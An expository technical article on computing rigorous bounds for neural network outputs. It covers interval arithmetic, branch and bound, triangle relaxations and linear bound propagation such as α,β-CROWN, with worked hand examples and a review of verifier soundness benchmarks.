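# Global optimisation and nonlinear constraint solvers for bounding neural network outputs

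## What it means to bound a network's output, and how branch and bound does it

A trained neural network is a fixed function, so on any given set of inputs it has a largest and a smallest output. Finding those two values is a problem of global optimisation, which looks for the best value a function takes anywhere in its domain, not just near some starting point. Researchers have tried general-purpose global optimisers on networks since about 2009. Over the same years they have also built network verifiers, programs designed only to prove or refute statements about the outputs of neural networks.

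A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. Three activation functions matter here. The ReLU, max(0, z), leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. With one hidden layer and one output the whole network is

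f(x) = c + v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ),

where σ is the activation function and the other letters, apart from the input x, are numbers that training has fixed.

The inputs usually form a box, a set in which each variable ranges over its own interval. The bounding problem is to find the minimum and maximum of f(x) over all x in the box. Without the activation functions, this would be trivial because f would be linear. Its minimum would be at the corner where every variable with a positive coefficient is as small as possible and every variable with a negative coefficient is as large as possible. Even with only ReLU activations, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable on every instance as networks grow.

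The exact minimum is often unnecessary. An output bound is a number that the output cannot pass anywhere on the box. If the true minimum is 3, then 2.5 and −40 are both valid lower bounds, but 2.5 rules out more possible outputs.

### What a bound proves, and why searching proves nothing

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. If every pixel of an image with the correct label y can move up or down by at most ε, the resulting images fill a box around the original. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, express the property of interest using a margin h(x), the score of y minus the highest score among the other labels. If a lower bound on h over the box is positive, the network gives every image in the box the label y. An image in the box with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample to the property.

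Control engineers have a similar need. Nugroho, Taha and Hoang (2020), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Parameterization Using Interval-Based Global Optimization*, compute constants that describe how sharply a system's behaviour can change, each defined as a maximum over a box. An estimate above the true maximum makes the resulting design too conservative, while one below it can produce an unstable system. If sampling errs, it can only underestimate, which is the more dangerous error, because the largest value among even a million sampled points can fall short of the true maximum but never exceed it.

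Gradient search follows the function's slope downhill and finds lower values than blind sampling does, but it has the same defect. It stops where the slope is zero, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) points out that it cannot guarantee that such a point is the global minimum.

Zhou and colleagues showed that attacks can miss real counterexamples by building networks with counterexamples hidden inside. They trained 26 small networks to give a chosen point in the box the wrong label while resisting gradient attacks everywhere else. They kept the margin of the wrong label small because a large margin would make the point easier for a search to find. They then attacked each box with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 gradient steps and a second suite of attacks, and kept only the planted points that every attack had missed. This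 left 206 cases that anyone relying on the attacks would have wrongly called safe. In two of the networks, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly labelled input, in boxes that reached 0.5 and 0.2 to each side of the centre.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

To prove something about every point in a box, a computation has to treat infinitely many points at once. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by an interval and each operation by a rule on intervals:

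- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

The ReLU, sigmoid and tanh functions never decrease, so their minimum and maximum over an interval are their values at its two ends. Interval arithmetic can therefore pass a box through a whole network, layer by layer, with a small multiple of the computation needed for one ordinary evaluation.

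Each rule returns an interval that contains every result the operation can give. In *Mathematically Rigorous Global Optimization in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Rump calls this the most important property of interval operations, because if every step contains the true values, so does the end result. For the same reason, Kulisch, Hammer and colleagues (1993) observe in *Global Optimization* that an interval evaluation always includes the function's values in a valley, however narrow the valley is. The planted points in the networks of Zhou and colleagues are valleys of this kind.

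The bounds from interval arithmetic can be wider than the true range. For example, f(x) = x − x² on [0, 1] has a true range of [0, 0.25], with the maximum at x = 0.5. In interval arithmetic, x and x² both have the range [0, 1], so their difference is [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], which is eight times as wide as the true range. The lower bound of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval subtraction allows this because it treats the two terms as unrelated even though both depend on x, which is known as the dependency problem.

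Rewriting the formula can tighten the bounds. *Interval dependency*, in the documentation of the software package PyUncertainNumber, shows that x(1 − x) gives [0, 1], while the equivalent 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², in which x occurs only once, gives the exact range [0, 0.25]. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta confirm in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* that formulas using each variable once always give exact ranges, but prove that no rewriting works for some functions, even one as simple as x₁³ − x₁x₂. A network is unlikely to allow such a rewriting anyway, because every input feeds many neurons whose outputs are combined again in the next layer.

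Splitting the box into smaller boxes is the remedy that always works. On [0, 0.5] the interval result for x − x² is [−0.25, 0.5], and on [0.5, 1] it is [−0.5, 0.75]. Every x lies in one of the two halves, so the true range lies in the union of the two results.

| Equal boxes | Interval result for x − x² |
|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] |
| 2 | [−0.5, 0.75] |
| 4 | [−0.25, 0.5] |
| N (even) | [−1/N, 0.25 + 1/N] |

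The error in each bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the boxes. For a function of one variable, an error of 0.01 requires a hundred boxes.

A small network behaves the same way. Bunel and colleagues' running example has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU neurons, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). The output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y > −5. Interval arithmetic puts both a and b in [0, 4], so y ≥ −8, which is too weak. The true minimum is −4, because a is positive only when x₁ + x₂ > 0 and b only when x₁ + x₂ < 0, so they are never both positive. Splitting the range of x₁ in half raises the interval bound to −6. Splitting the range of x₂ as well makes four boxes, and interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −4 on each, which proves that y > −5.

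### The branch-and-bound loop

Cutting a box into equal pieces wastes effort, since most pieces are far from the minimum. Branch and bound splits only the pieces that could still contain it. Kearfott's 2009 review, *Interval Computations, Rigor and Non-Rigor in Deterministic Continuous Global Optimization*, gives the general procedure, and Bunel and colleagues give a version for networks. The procedure for finding a minimum is as follows.

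1. Compute a lower bound on f over the whole box. Evaluate f at some point in the box as well: the minimum cannot be higher than a value the function really takes. Keep the lowest such value found so far.
2. Choose a box from the list, commonly the one with the lowest lower bound, and split it, for instance by halving its longest side.
3. Compute a lower bound on each part, and try a point or two in each in the hope of a lower value.
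4. Discard every box whose lower bound is no lower than the best value found so far. Nothing in it can improve on that value.
5. Compare the best value with the lowest lower bound among the remaining boxes. The true minimum lies between the two. If the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop; otherwise return to step 2.

A maximum needs no separate method, because the maximum of f is minus the minimum of −f.

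As an example, the branch and bound loop can be used to find the minimum of x − x² over [0, 1], with interval arithmetic for the lower bounds and a tolerance of 0.1. The point x = 0 gives the true minimum, 0, so the best value stays at 0 throughout.

| Box split | Lower bounds on the two halves | Lower bound on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | −1 |
| [0, 1] | −0.25 and −0.5 | −0.5 |
| [0.5, 1] | −0.0625 and −0.25 | −0.25 |
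| [0.75, 1] | −0.0156 and −0.125 | −0.25 |
| [0, 0.5] | −0.0625 and 0 (discarded) | −0.125 |
| [0.875, 1] | −0.0039 and −0.0625 | −0.0625 |

The loop computes bounds on eleven boxes and stops once it has shown that the minimum lies between −0.0625 and 0. Dividing the domain into equal boxes would have required sixteen to get the same bound. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly with more variables and tighter tolerances.

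The maximum of the same function is harder to bound. The curve is almost flat near x = 0.5, so many boxes contain values very close to 0.25, and the interval bound on each of them is slightly above 0.25. With boxes of width 1/64, fifteen of the 64 cannot be discarded even when the best value found is exactly 0.25. Optimisation researchers call this crowding of small boxes around a solution the cluster problem, and *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction* (Neumaier, 2004) gives ways to avoid it.

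A solver can also discard a box inside the search region, without comparing function values, if it can show that the function has no stationary point there. Rump gives an example with a function of two variables on the box 0.875 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.25, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.75, which lies well inside the search region. An interval evaluation of the derivative with respect to x₁ gives [0.0033, 4.9052]. The function therefore increases with x₁ everywhere on the box, so it has no stationary point there and cannot have its global minimum there.

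### Relaxations, and the cost of splitting

Interval arithmetic can give the lower bound in step 3, but only a crude one. Most modern optimisers get theirs from a relaxation. Kearfott defines a relaxation of a minimisation problem as another problem that allows at least the same points and whose objective is nowhere higher than the original's. Its minimum therefore cannot exceed the true one. The skill is in choosing a relaxation that a computer can solve exactly, such as a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints.

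In the running example, this gives the exact range of f without any splitting. With w = x², the function becomes f = x − w, and two straight lines enclose the parabola w = x² on [0, 1]. The chord through its end points lies above it, so w ≤ x. The tangent at x = 0.5 lies below it, so w ≥ x − 0.25. Substituting these bounds into f gives 0 ≤ f ≤ 0.25. The lines preserve the information that x² grows with x, which interval arithmetic loses.

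Exact results like this are luck. A network contains many nonlinear steps, each with its own pair of lines, and the slack between the lines adds up from layer to layer. This also happens in linear bound propagation, which substitutes such lines backwards until they bound the output by a linear function of the input. But the slack shrinks quickly as the box gets smaller. On an interval of width d, the chord lies at most d²/4 above the parabola, so halving the interval cuts the worst error to a quarter, while the error of interval arithmetic in the same example only halves. For a ReLU, the relaxation error disappears once the box is small enough that the neuron's input has the same sign throughout, because the ReLU is then a straight line on that box.

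Kearfott proves a similar general result. If the errors in the objective and in the set of allowed points both shrink to zero, the minimum of the relaxation converges to the true minimum. Splitting is the usual way to shrink these errors.

Branch and bound can produce too many boxes to process, because halving each of n inputs once makes 2ⁿ boxes. The networks of Zhou and colleagues take 10, 25 or 75 inputs, which gives 1,024, about 34 million or nearly 4 × 10²² boxes. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which gives about 10²³⁶. Branch and bound discards many boxes before splitting them, but no discarding rule reliably removes that many.

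Bunel and colleagues found that splitting inputs works very well on small problems with few inputs but often fails on large ones. As an alternative, they split on unstable neurons, the ReLU neurons whose input can be positive or negative on the region under study. One branch assumes that the neuron's input is at most zero and the other that it is at least zero, so the neuron is linear in each. The number of branches no longer depends on the number of inputs, but it can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, since k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. For an image classifier, this is still usually better than splitting inputs. A sigmoid or tanh neuron never becomes exactly linear, however it is split, so a solver can only keep cutting its range into shorter pieces. Splitting the ranges of continuous variables, whether inputs or intermediate values, is called spatial branch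 and bound.

### How large can the output be, and can it exceed c?

An optimiser finds the largest value the output can take. A constraint solver checks whether any point meets a list of conditions, so it can be used to check whether the output can exceed c. Neumaier, in *Complete search for constrained global optimization*, illustrates the difference with balls. Checking whether 13 balls can all touch a central ball of the same size is a constraint problem, and it turns out they can't. Finding the smallest central ball that all 13 can touch is an optimisation problem, and the solution has a radius about 1.09 times that of the others.

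A program that finds the maximum output can also decide whether the output can exceed c, by comparing the maximum with c. A program that only decides whether the output can exceed a given value can approximate the maximum by repeated checks. If the maximum lies between 0 and 1, checking whether the output can exceed 0.5 halves that range, and ten such checks narrow it to less than a thousandth.

Bunel and colleagues use the link to put every property in a single form. To prove that a weighted combination of outputs stays above b, they add a layer that computes the combination minus b and check whether the minimum of the extended network is positive. A property of the form "this or that" becomes the maximum of two such quantities, and "this and that" becomes the minimum. This simplifies the branch-and-bound loop, which starts with zero in place of the best value found, discards every box whose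 lower bound is above zero, and stops as soon as it finds a point where the output is below zero.

Answering a yes-or-no question can take far less computation than finding the full optimum, depending on where the threshold falls. Interval arithmetic needs five boxes to show that x − x² never exceeds 0.6 on [0, 1]. To show that it never exceeds 0.26, repeated halving must produce boxes as narrow as 1/128 near the middle. With the threshold at 0.25, the exact maximum, the loop never ends, because the interval bound approaches 0.25 from above without reaching it.

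### Sound, complete and rigorous

A method is sound if every statement it proves is true. It is complete if it can prove or refute every statement, given enough time. One pass of interval arithmetic over a network is sound but incomplete, because it may fail to prove a true statement, as it did with the bound of −8 above. Adding branch and bound makes it complete, up to the chosen tolerance. Gradient attacks can refute a property but never prove one.

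These definitions describe methods on paper, where arithmetic is exact. Computers round, and a method that is sound on paper can return a wrong bound when the rounding errors fall badly. A program is rigorous if it is sound even with those errors counted, which it can achieve through directed rounding, that is, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Kearfott sorts global optimisation software into four levels by what it can claim:

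1. It finds an approximate local optimum.
2. It uses statistics or rules of thumb to find points that may be global optima.
3. It searches systematically for the global optimum, on the assumption that the arithmetic is exact and that every iterative calculation has converged.
4. It gives bounds on the global optimum that amount to a mathematical proof.

BARON, a leading commercial optimiser, belongs on level 3. It uses interval computations internally, but its makers do not claim that it is rigorous as a whole. Kearfott's own program, GlobSol, is designed for level 4, and Kearfott concedes that BARON solved more problems and solved them faster. The review does not attribute the difference to rigour. It argues that most steps can be made rigorous with little extra computation, and that the exception is proving that a point satisfies all the constraints exactly, which takes a lot. This proof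 is not needed when a network is bounded directly as a function on a box, because every point in the box is allowed. It is needed when a solver writes the network out as a long list of equations between intermediate values.

How much rigour is needed depends on the use. In Kearfott's example, the manager of a plant that costs $50 million a month to run would be happy with any setting that saves 5 per cent, whereas a mathematician's proof may depend on a function never falling below 1. A claim that no small change to an input can alter the network's label needs the same rigour as the proof.

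Software bugs, as well as rounding, threaten soundness in practice. Zhou and colleagues tested four network verifiers on their benchmark of instances with hidden counterexamples, and three of the verifiers reported false statements as proved. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on all ten instances from two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values by its mean. Both programs used a library that computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window did not. The library's developers have since fixed the fault. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, gave false proofs on 29 of 30 instances from three other networks. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside optimiser, Gurobi, but the cause remained unknown. The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of the benchmark for the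 field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes it with the note that every instance has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably points to a bug.

Three families of program apply these ideas to networks. Interval solvers bound formulas with interval arithmetic and its refinements. Many also use interval constraint propagation, which applies each constraint forwards and backwards to shrink the variables' ranges before splitting. Optimisers based on linear or convex relaxations, such as BARON, take their bounds from an easier problem, which they build by adding a variable for each intermediate result or by constructing bounding functions operation by operation. Network verifiers run the same branch and bound loop with bounding and splitting rules designed for layers of neurons, which makes them fast on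 networks but of little use for other problems.

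## A three-neuron network bounded by hand

A network with three ReLU neurons is small enough to bound by hand, and it already shows how interval arithmetic and linear relaxations lose accuracy. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1]. It has two neurons in the first layer and one in the second:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ + x₂/2 and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = a₁ − a₂, and the final output is ReLU(y − 1).

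The final output is 0 everywhere on the box. The outputs of two ReLUs never differ by more than their inputs do, so |y| ≤ |z₁ − z₂| = |x₂|/2 ≤ 0.5. The extremes are y = 0.5 at (0, 1) and y = −0.5 at (1, −1). A solver does not use this shortcut, so it has to establish y ≤ 1 by its own methods to prove that the final output is 0. The true maximum of y is 0.5, so the solver's upper bound can be up to 0.5 too high and still prove this.

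### Interval arithmetic and shared inputs

Interval arithmetic puts z₁ in [−2, 2] and z₂ in [−1.5, 1.5], so a₁ lies in [0, 2] and a₂ in [0, 1.5]. Subtracting gives y in [−1.5, 2] and a final output of up to 1.

The output y can reach its upper bound of 2 only if a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0 at the same point, but a₁ is 2 only at (1, 1), where a₂ is 1.5. This is the dependency problem again, now between two neurons that share inputs, and it is the first of three sources of looseness in the example. It affects any generic solver that evaluates a network by interval arithmetic alone, and it recurs at every layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that interval bounds on deep networks often become vacuous, or too wide to prove anything.

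Solvers based on linear relaxations avoid most of this. Many add an auxiliary variable for each intermediate result and keep z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y = a₁ − a₂ as exact equations, so they approximate only the ReLUs.

### The triangle relaxation

The standard approximation comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. Its output a then satisfies

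a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities hold for any ReLU. The third keeps a on or below the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which lies above the ReLU's graph because the graph bends upwards. The three lines enclose a triangle, and no smaller convex region contains the graph. The neuron is stable if l ≥ 0, in which case a = z, or if u ≤ 0, in which case a = 0.

A solver can also start from an exact description of the ReLU, using a variable d that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, with the constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud and a ≤ z − l(1 − d). Bunel and colleagues show that letting d take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the same triangle. The two upper limits on a are equal when d = (z − l)/(u − l), and their value there is the chord.

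In the example the chords are a₁ ≤ 1 + z₁/2 and a₂ ≤ 3/4 + z₂/2. To make y large, the LP takes the largest allowed a₁ and the smallest allowed a₂, so

y ≤ 1 + z₁/2 − max(0, z₂).

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1.25 at x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 1, where z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0. The real a₁ there is 0.5, but the triangle allows 1.25, which corresponds to setting the switch d to 5/8. The smallest y is −1, at (1, −1), where the triangle allows a₂ = 1 although the real value is 0.5.

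The LP therefore bounds y within [−1, 1.25]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 2], and the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The bound on the final output falls from 1 to 0.25, which still does not prove that the output is 0.

### One line below, with an adjustable slope

Branch and bound may need thousands of bounds, and solving an LP for each is slow. Linear bound propagation avoids the LP by using only one line above each ReLU and one below. The chord stays as the upper line. The lower bound a ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z where z is positive and at most 0 where z is negative.

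An upper bound on y needs the upper line for a₁ and the lower line for a₂:

y ≤ 1 + z₁/2 − αz₂ = 1 + (1/2 − α)x₁ + (1/2 − α/2)x₂.

The bound is now a linear function of the inputs, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. Each input there is 1 or −1, matching the sign of its coefficient, so each coefficient contributes its absolute value.

| Slope α | Linear upper bound on y | Maximum over the box |
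|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 + x₂/4 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 − x₁/2 | 1.5 |

With α = 0, the bound is no better than interval arithmetic's. With α = 1/2, the x₁ terms cancel and the bound is 1.25, the same as the LP's. Every other slope gives a looser bound, since the maximum is 2 − 1.5α for α < 1/2 and 1 + α/2 for α > 1/2.

A lower bound on y uses the lower line for a₁ and the chord for a₂. Any slope from 1/4 to 1/2 for the lower line gives −1, which again matches the LP. A slope of 1 gives −2, which is worse than the −1.5 from interval arithmetic, so a badly chosen line can loosen the bound more than the dependency problem does.

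In general, the best slopes give the same bound as the LP, as long as both methods use the same ranges [l, u] for the neurons. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the slopes act as variables in the LP's dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value.

Early methods fixed the slope by a rule. Two of the best known, CROWN and DeepPoly, were published separately, but *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes them as mathematically identical. Both methods typically choose a slope of 0 or 1 according to the neuron's range, which here would give bounds of 2 or 1.5. An older method, Fast-Lin, makes the lower line parallel to the chord, which happens to be the best choice in this example because the chord for a₂ has slope 1/2.

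*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead optimises every slope. Its method, α-CROWN, repeatedly computes the bound, works out how it would change with each slope, and adjusts the slopes to tighten it. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the optimisation doesn't have to find the best ones.

### The general algorithm

For a deeper network, linear bound propagation works from the output back to the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the procedure for general networks. For a ReLU network, a lower bound on an output F takes these steps:

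1. Find a range [l, u] for the input of every ReLU. For the first layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range. For a later layer, run this same procedure with the neuron's input in the place of F.
2. Write F as a linear function of the last layer's activations.
3. Replace each activation by a line in its input z. Where its coefficient is positive, use the lower line αz; where it is negative, use the chord. Replace a stable neuron by z or 0. Add up the constants.
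4. Write each z as the weighted sum that defines it. This step is exact.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the network's inputs remain. The result has the form F(x) ≥ g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ + d.
6. Take the minimum of the right-hand side over the box.

Step 3 depends on the signs because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Step 6 needs no search, because the signs of the coefficients pick out the corner where a linear function is smallest. For a box with centre m that extends ε to each side in every direction, the minimum is

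g·m + d − ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

Interval arithmetic replaces each neuron with a lower and an upper bound as soon as it reaches that neuron. Back-substitution inserts numerical bounds only when it reaches the inputs, so terms from different neurons can cancel first, as the x₁ terms did above.

One pass takes about as long as one backward pass in training, which computes the gradient of a network's error. The whole calculation takes longer because every layer needs its own ranges, and Salman and colleagues report that running time grows with the square of the number of layers. The operations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once. Li and colleagues report handling tens of thousands.

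That speed can matter more than the quality of each bound. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier, which optimises the slopes, with one from *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019), which solves an LP for each piece and uses a second neural network to choose which neuron to split. On the deepest of three image classifiers, the LP-based verifier needed an average of 196 branches and 1,846 seconds per property, while Xu and colleagues' verifier needed 1,439 branches but 82 seconds.

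The method has since grown into α,β-CROWN, a network verifier that combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It also handles sigmoid, tanh and many other operations, each with its own pair of lines. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN placed first of 13 tools in the field's annual competition.

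### Relaxing each neuron separately

Neither the LP nor the best slope gives a bound below 1.25, although the true maximum is 0.5. Both methods keep the exact relation between the inputs and z₁ and z₂, but they lose the relation between the two ReLUs. The triangle for a₁ allows any point between the ReLU's graph and the chord, regardless of the value of a₂. At (−0.5, 1), a₁ can therefore be as high as 1.25 while a₂ stays at 0.

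A constraint that covers both neurons closes the gap. Since z₁ = z₂ + x₂/2, and the ReLU of a sum is at most the sum of the ReLUs,

a₁ − a₂ ≤ ReLU(x₂/2) ≤ (1 + x₂)/4.

The last step uses the ordinary chord for a ReLU whose input ranges over [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding this single inequality to the LP lowers the bound on y to exactly 0.5.

This second source of looseness affects both network verifiers and generic solvers. A generic optimiser that relaxes each ReLU by its triangle also gets 1.25 here. It can do worse on smooth activations if it splits a tanh into several elementary operations and relaxes each separately, as in the later case of tanh networks.

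Rebuilding the network does not help in general. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. For example, if the function is written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. This network has only one unstable neuron, so the bound can be loose even without a second ReLU, because the relaxation does not account for the dependence between x₁ − x₂ and the x₂ outside the ReLU.

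Relaxing several neurons together gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) do it only for a few neurons, which they choose with the rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to split. Adding the method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49 per cent more queries than the unmodified version on fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits, and cut the running time by 17 per cent. These figures don't compare the method with the competition's leading tools. α,β-CROWN tightens its relaxations with cutting planes, extra linear constraints that remove part of a relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network.

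Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even the tightest convex relaxation of whole layers can be wrong by any amount. In their example, a first layer can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the pair (u₁, u₂), which is at least 1 for every pair the first layer can produce. But any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, and scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. The same limit applies to sigmoid and tanh networks. To be complete, a verifier that relies on convex relaxations must therefore also use another method, usually splitting.

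### Wide ranges make the next layer worse

The third source of looseness is at the final neuron, ReLU(w) with w = y − 1. Its triangle depends on the range the solver uses for w. Interval arithmetic gives [−2.5, 1], so the chord is (w + 2.5)/3.5. The LP limits w to at most 0.25, but at w = 0.25 this chord still allows an output of 2.75/3.5, or about 0.79. If the solver first computes the range of w with the LP, it gets [−2, 0.25]. The chord becomes (w + 2)/9, and the bound on the output falls to 0.25 without any change to the first layer.

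Generic solvers and network verifiers both face this problem. Salman and colleagues point out that each loose range makes the later ones looser, a particular difficulty in deep networks. Computing every range with LPs would help, but it takes two LPs per neuron, and a practical network can have millions of neurons. Lu and Kumar observe that verifiers therefore mostly use rough estimates for the intermediate ranges and reserve the accurate method for the final output.

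Optimised slopes can give a tighter bound than an LP because the LP must fix its ranges in advance; treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN computes the ranges with the same adjustable slopes as the output bound, so it can tighten both together. In the example, tuning the slopes for w gives a bound of 0.25, while the LP built on interval ranges gives 0.79. Xu and colleagues found the same effect on a real network, where their optimised bound soon became tighter than that of an LP built on the initial ranges. An LP rebuilt with the improved ranges was slightly tighter still.

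Ehlers also shrank the ranges by adding the statement under test to the LP. For the final output to be positive, y would have to exceed 1, so the solver adds y ≥ 1. This means a₁ ≥ 1 + a₂, while the chord requires a₁ ≤ 1 + z₁/2. Together they force z₁ ≥ 2a₂ ≥ 0, so the first neuron is stable and a₁ = z₁. In the next round the LP has y = z₁ − a₂ ≤ z₁ − z₂ = x₂/2 ≤ 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 1. The final output is therefore always 0, and the proof needs no splitting. On larger networks, a few rounds of tightening seldom complete the proof, and branch and bound has to finish it.

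### Splitting an input

Cutting the box at x₁ = 0 also completes the proof. Each half gives z₁ a shorter range, and therefore a lower chord.

| | x₁ in [−1, 0] | x₁ in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Range of z₁ | [−2, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| Chord above a₁ | (z₁ + 2)/3 | 2(z₁ + 1)/3 |
| Best slope α for a₂ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Linear upper bound on y | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Interval upper bound on y | 1 | 2 |

On both halves y is at most 5/6, so y − 1 is negative and the final output is 0. The chord's largest error, at z₁ = 0, has fallen from 1 to 2/3. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this kind of linear bound as exact at linear layers and inexact only at nonlinear operations, so a smaller error at the ReLUs tightens the final bound.

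The slopes have to change with the box. If the solver had kept α = 1/2, which was best for the whole box, it would have got a bound of 11/12 on the left half but 1.25 on the right, and it would have had to split again.

The choice of which input to split also matters. Li and colleagues describe a common rule that scores each input by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound times the width of its range, then splits the input with the highest score. Here the best bound on the whole box is 1 + x₂/4, so x₁ scores zero and the rule selects x₂. The resulting bounds are 2/3 on the lower half and 1 on the upper. The bound of 1 is just enough to show that the final output is 0, but splitting x₁ would have been better. Li and colleagues say that the rule does not always bring an improvement, though they often prefer it to cutting the longest side.

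The first cut does not improve the interval bound, which is still 2 on the right half. On a uniform grid of boxes with side h, for h up to 1, the interval bound on y is 0.5 + 1.5h. Four boxes of side 1 give 2, and 16 boxes of side 0.5 give 1.25. Halving the side again gives 64 boxes and a bound of 0.875, the first below 1. Branch and bound quarters only the boxes whose bound is above 1, so it finishes with 13 boxes, compared with two for linear bounds.

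### Splitting a neuron

Splitting on the first ReLU gives an upper bound of 0.5, which is the exact maximum and better than the bound from splitting on either input. In the branch where z₁ ≤ 0, a₁ is 0, so y = −a₂ ≤ 0. In the branch where z₁ ≥ 0, a₁ equals z₁, and the lower line with α = 1, a₂ ≥ z₂, gives y ≤ z₁ − z₂ = x₂/2 ≤ 0.5.

Back-substitution can give a loose lower bound even after every neuron has been split, because it ignores the split conditions. Splitting both neurons here makes four pieces, and y is linear on each. In the piece with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, y = x₁ + x₂. The closed-form minimum over the whole box is −2, at (−1, −1), but that point lies outside the piece because z₁ = −2 there. This bound is worse than the −1 available before any splitting, and no neuron is left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound is incomplete when its bounds ignore the split conditions.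 They restored completeness by calling an LP solver, which includes those conditions, on pieces where the fast method was stuck.

α,β-CROWN builds the conditions into the bound itself, which is the purpose of the β in its name. Where z₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₁ with β ≥ 0 can only lower a function, so y ≥ z₁ − βz₁ remains valid on the piece. With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, the true minimum there. In the piece with z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, where y = −z₂, adding z₁ gives y ≥ z₁ − z₂ = x₂/2 ≥ −0.5. The other two pieces give 0 and −0.5 without any correction, so the lower bound over the whole box is −0.5, which is exact.

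## Taylor models applied to a network's output in 2009

A tanh or sigmoid neuron stays curved however finely a solver splits its input range, so the quality of the bounds depends on how closely the solver approximates the curve. *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) is an early study of this problem.

De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder encountered the problem of maximising a network's output in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a system from the rewards it receives. Such a program often trains a network to estimate the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. To choose an action, the program fixes the state and searches a box of possible actions for the largest output. Training needs the same search, because each weight update uses the best value available in the next state. The program must therefore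 solve a global optimisation problem at every time step. De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder also wanted to find every action that attains the maximum.

### Searching for every maximum

Their networks had a single hidden layer of either tanh neurons or radial basis neurons, whose output is a bell-shaped function of the input that peaks at the neuron's centre. The search was the usual branch-and-bound loop with interval arithmetic, and it always split a box by halving its widest side.

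They added two steps that use interval bounds on the network's derivatives. The first, as in Rump's example, discards a box inside the search region if one of the derivatives cannot be zero anywhere in the box. If a box lies on the edge of the search region, the search keeps the part on the edge, because the output can be largest there while still rising. The second step, a contraction, combines the derivative bounds with the best value found so far to remove parts of a box where the output cannot reach that value.

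The loop ends with a list of small boxes that together contain every maximum. In one example, a network with two radial basis neurons reaches its maximum of 1 at both centres, and the search returned boxes around both.

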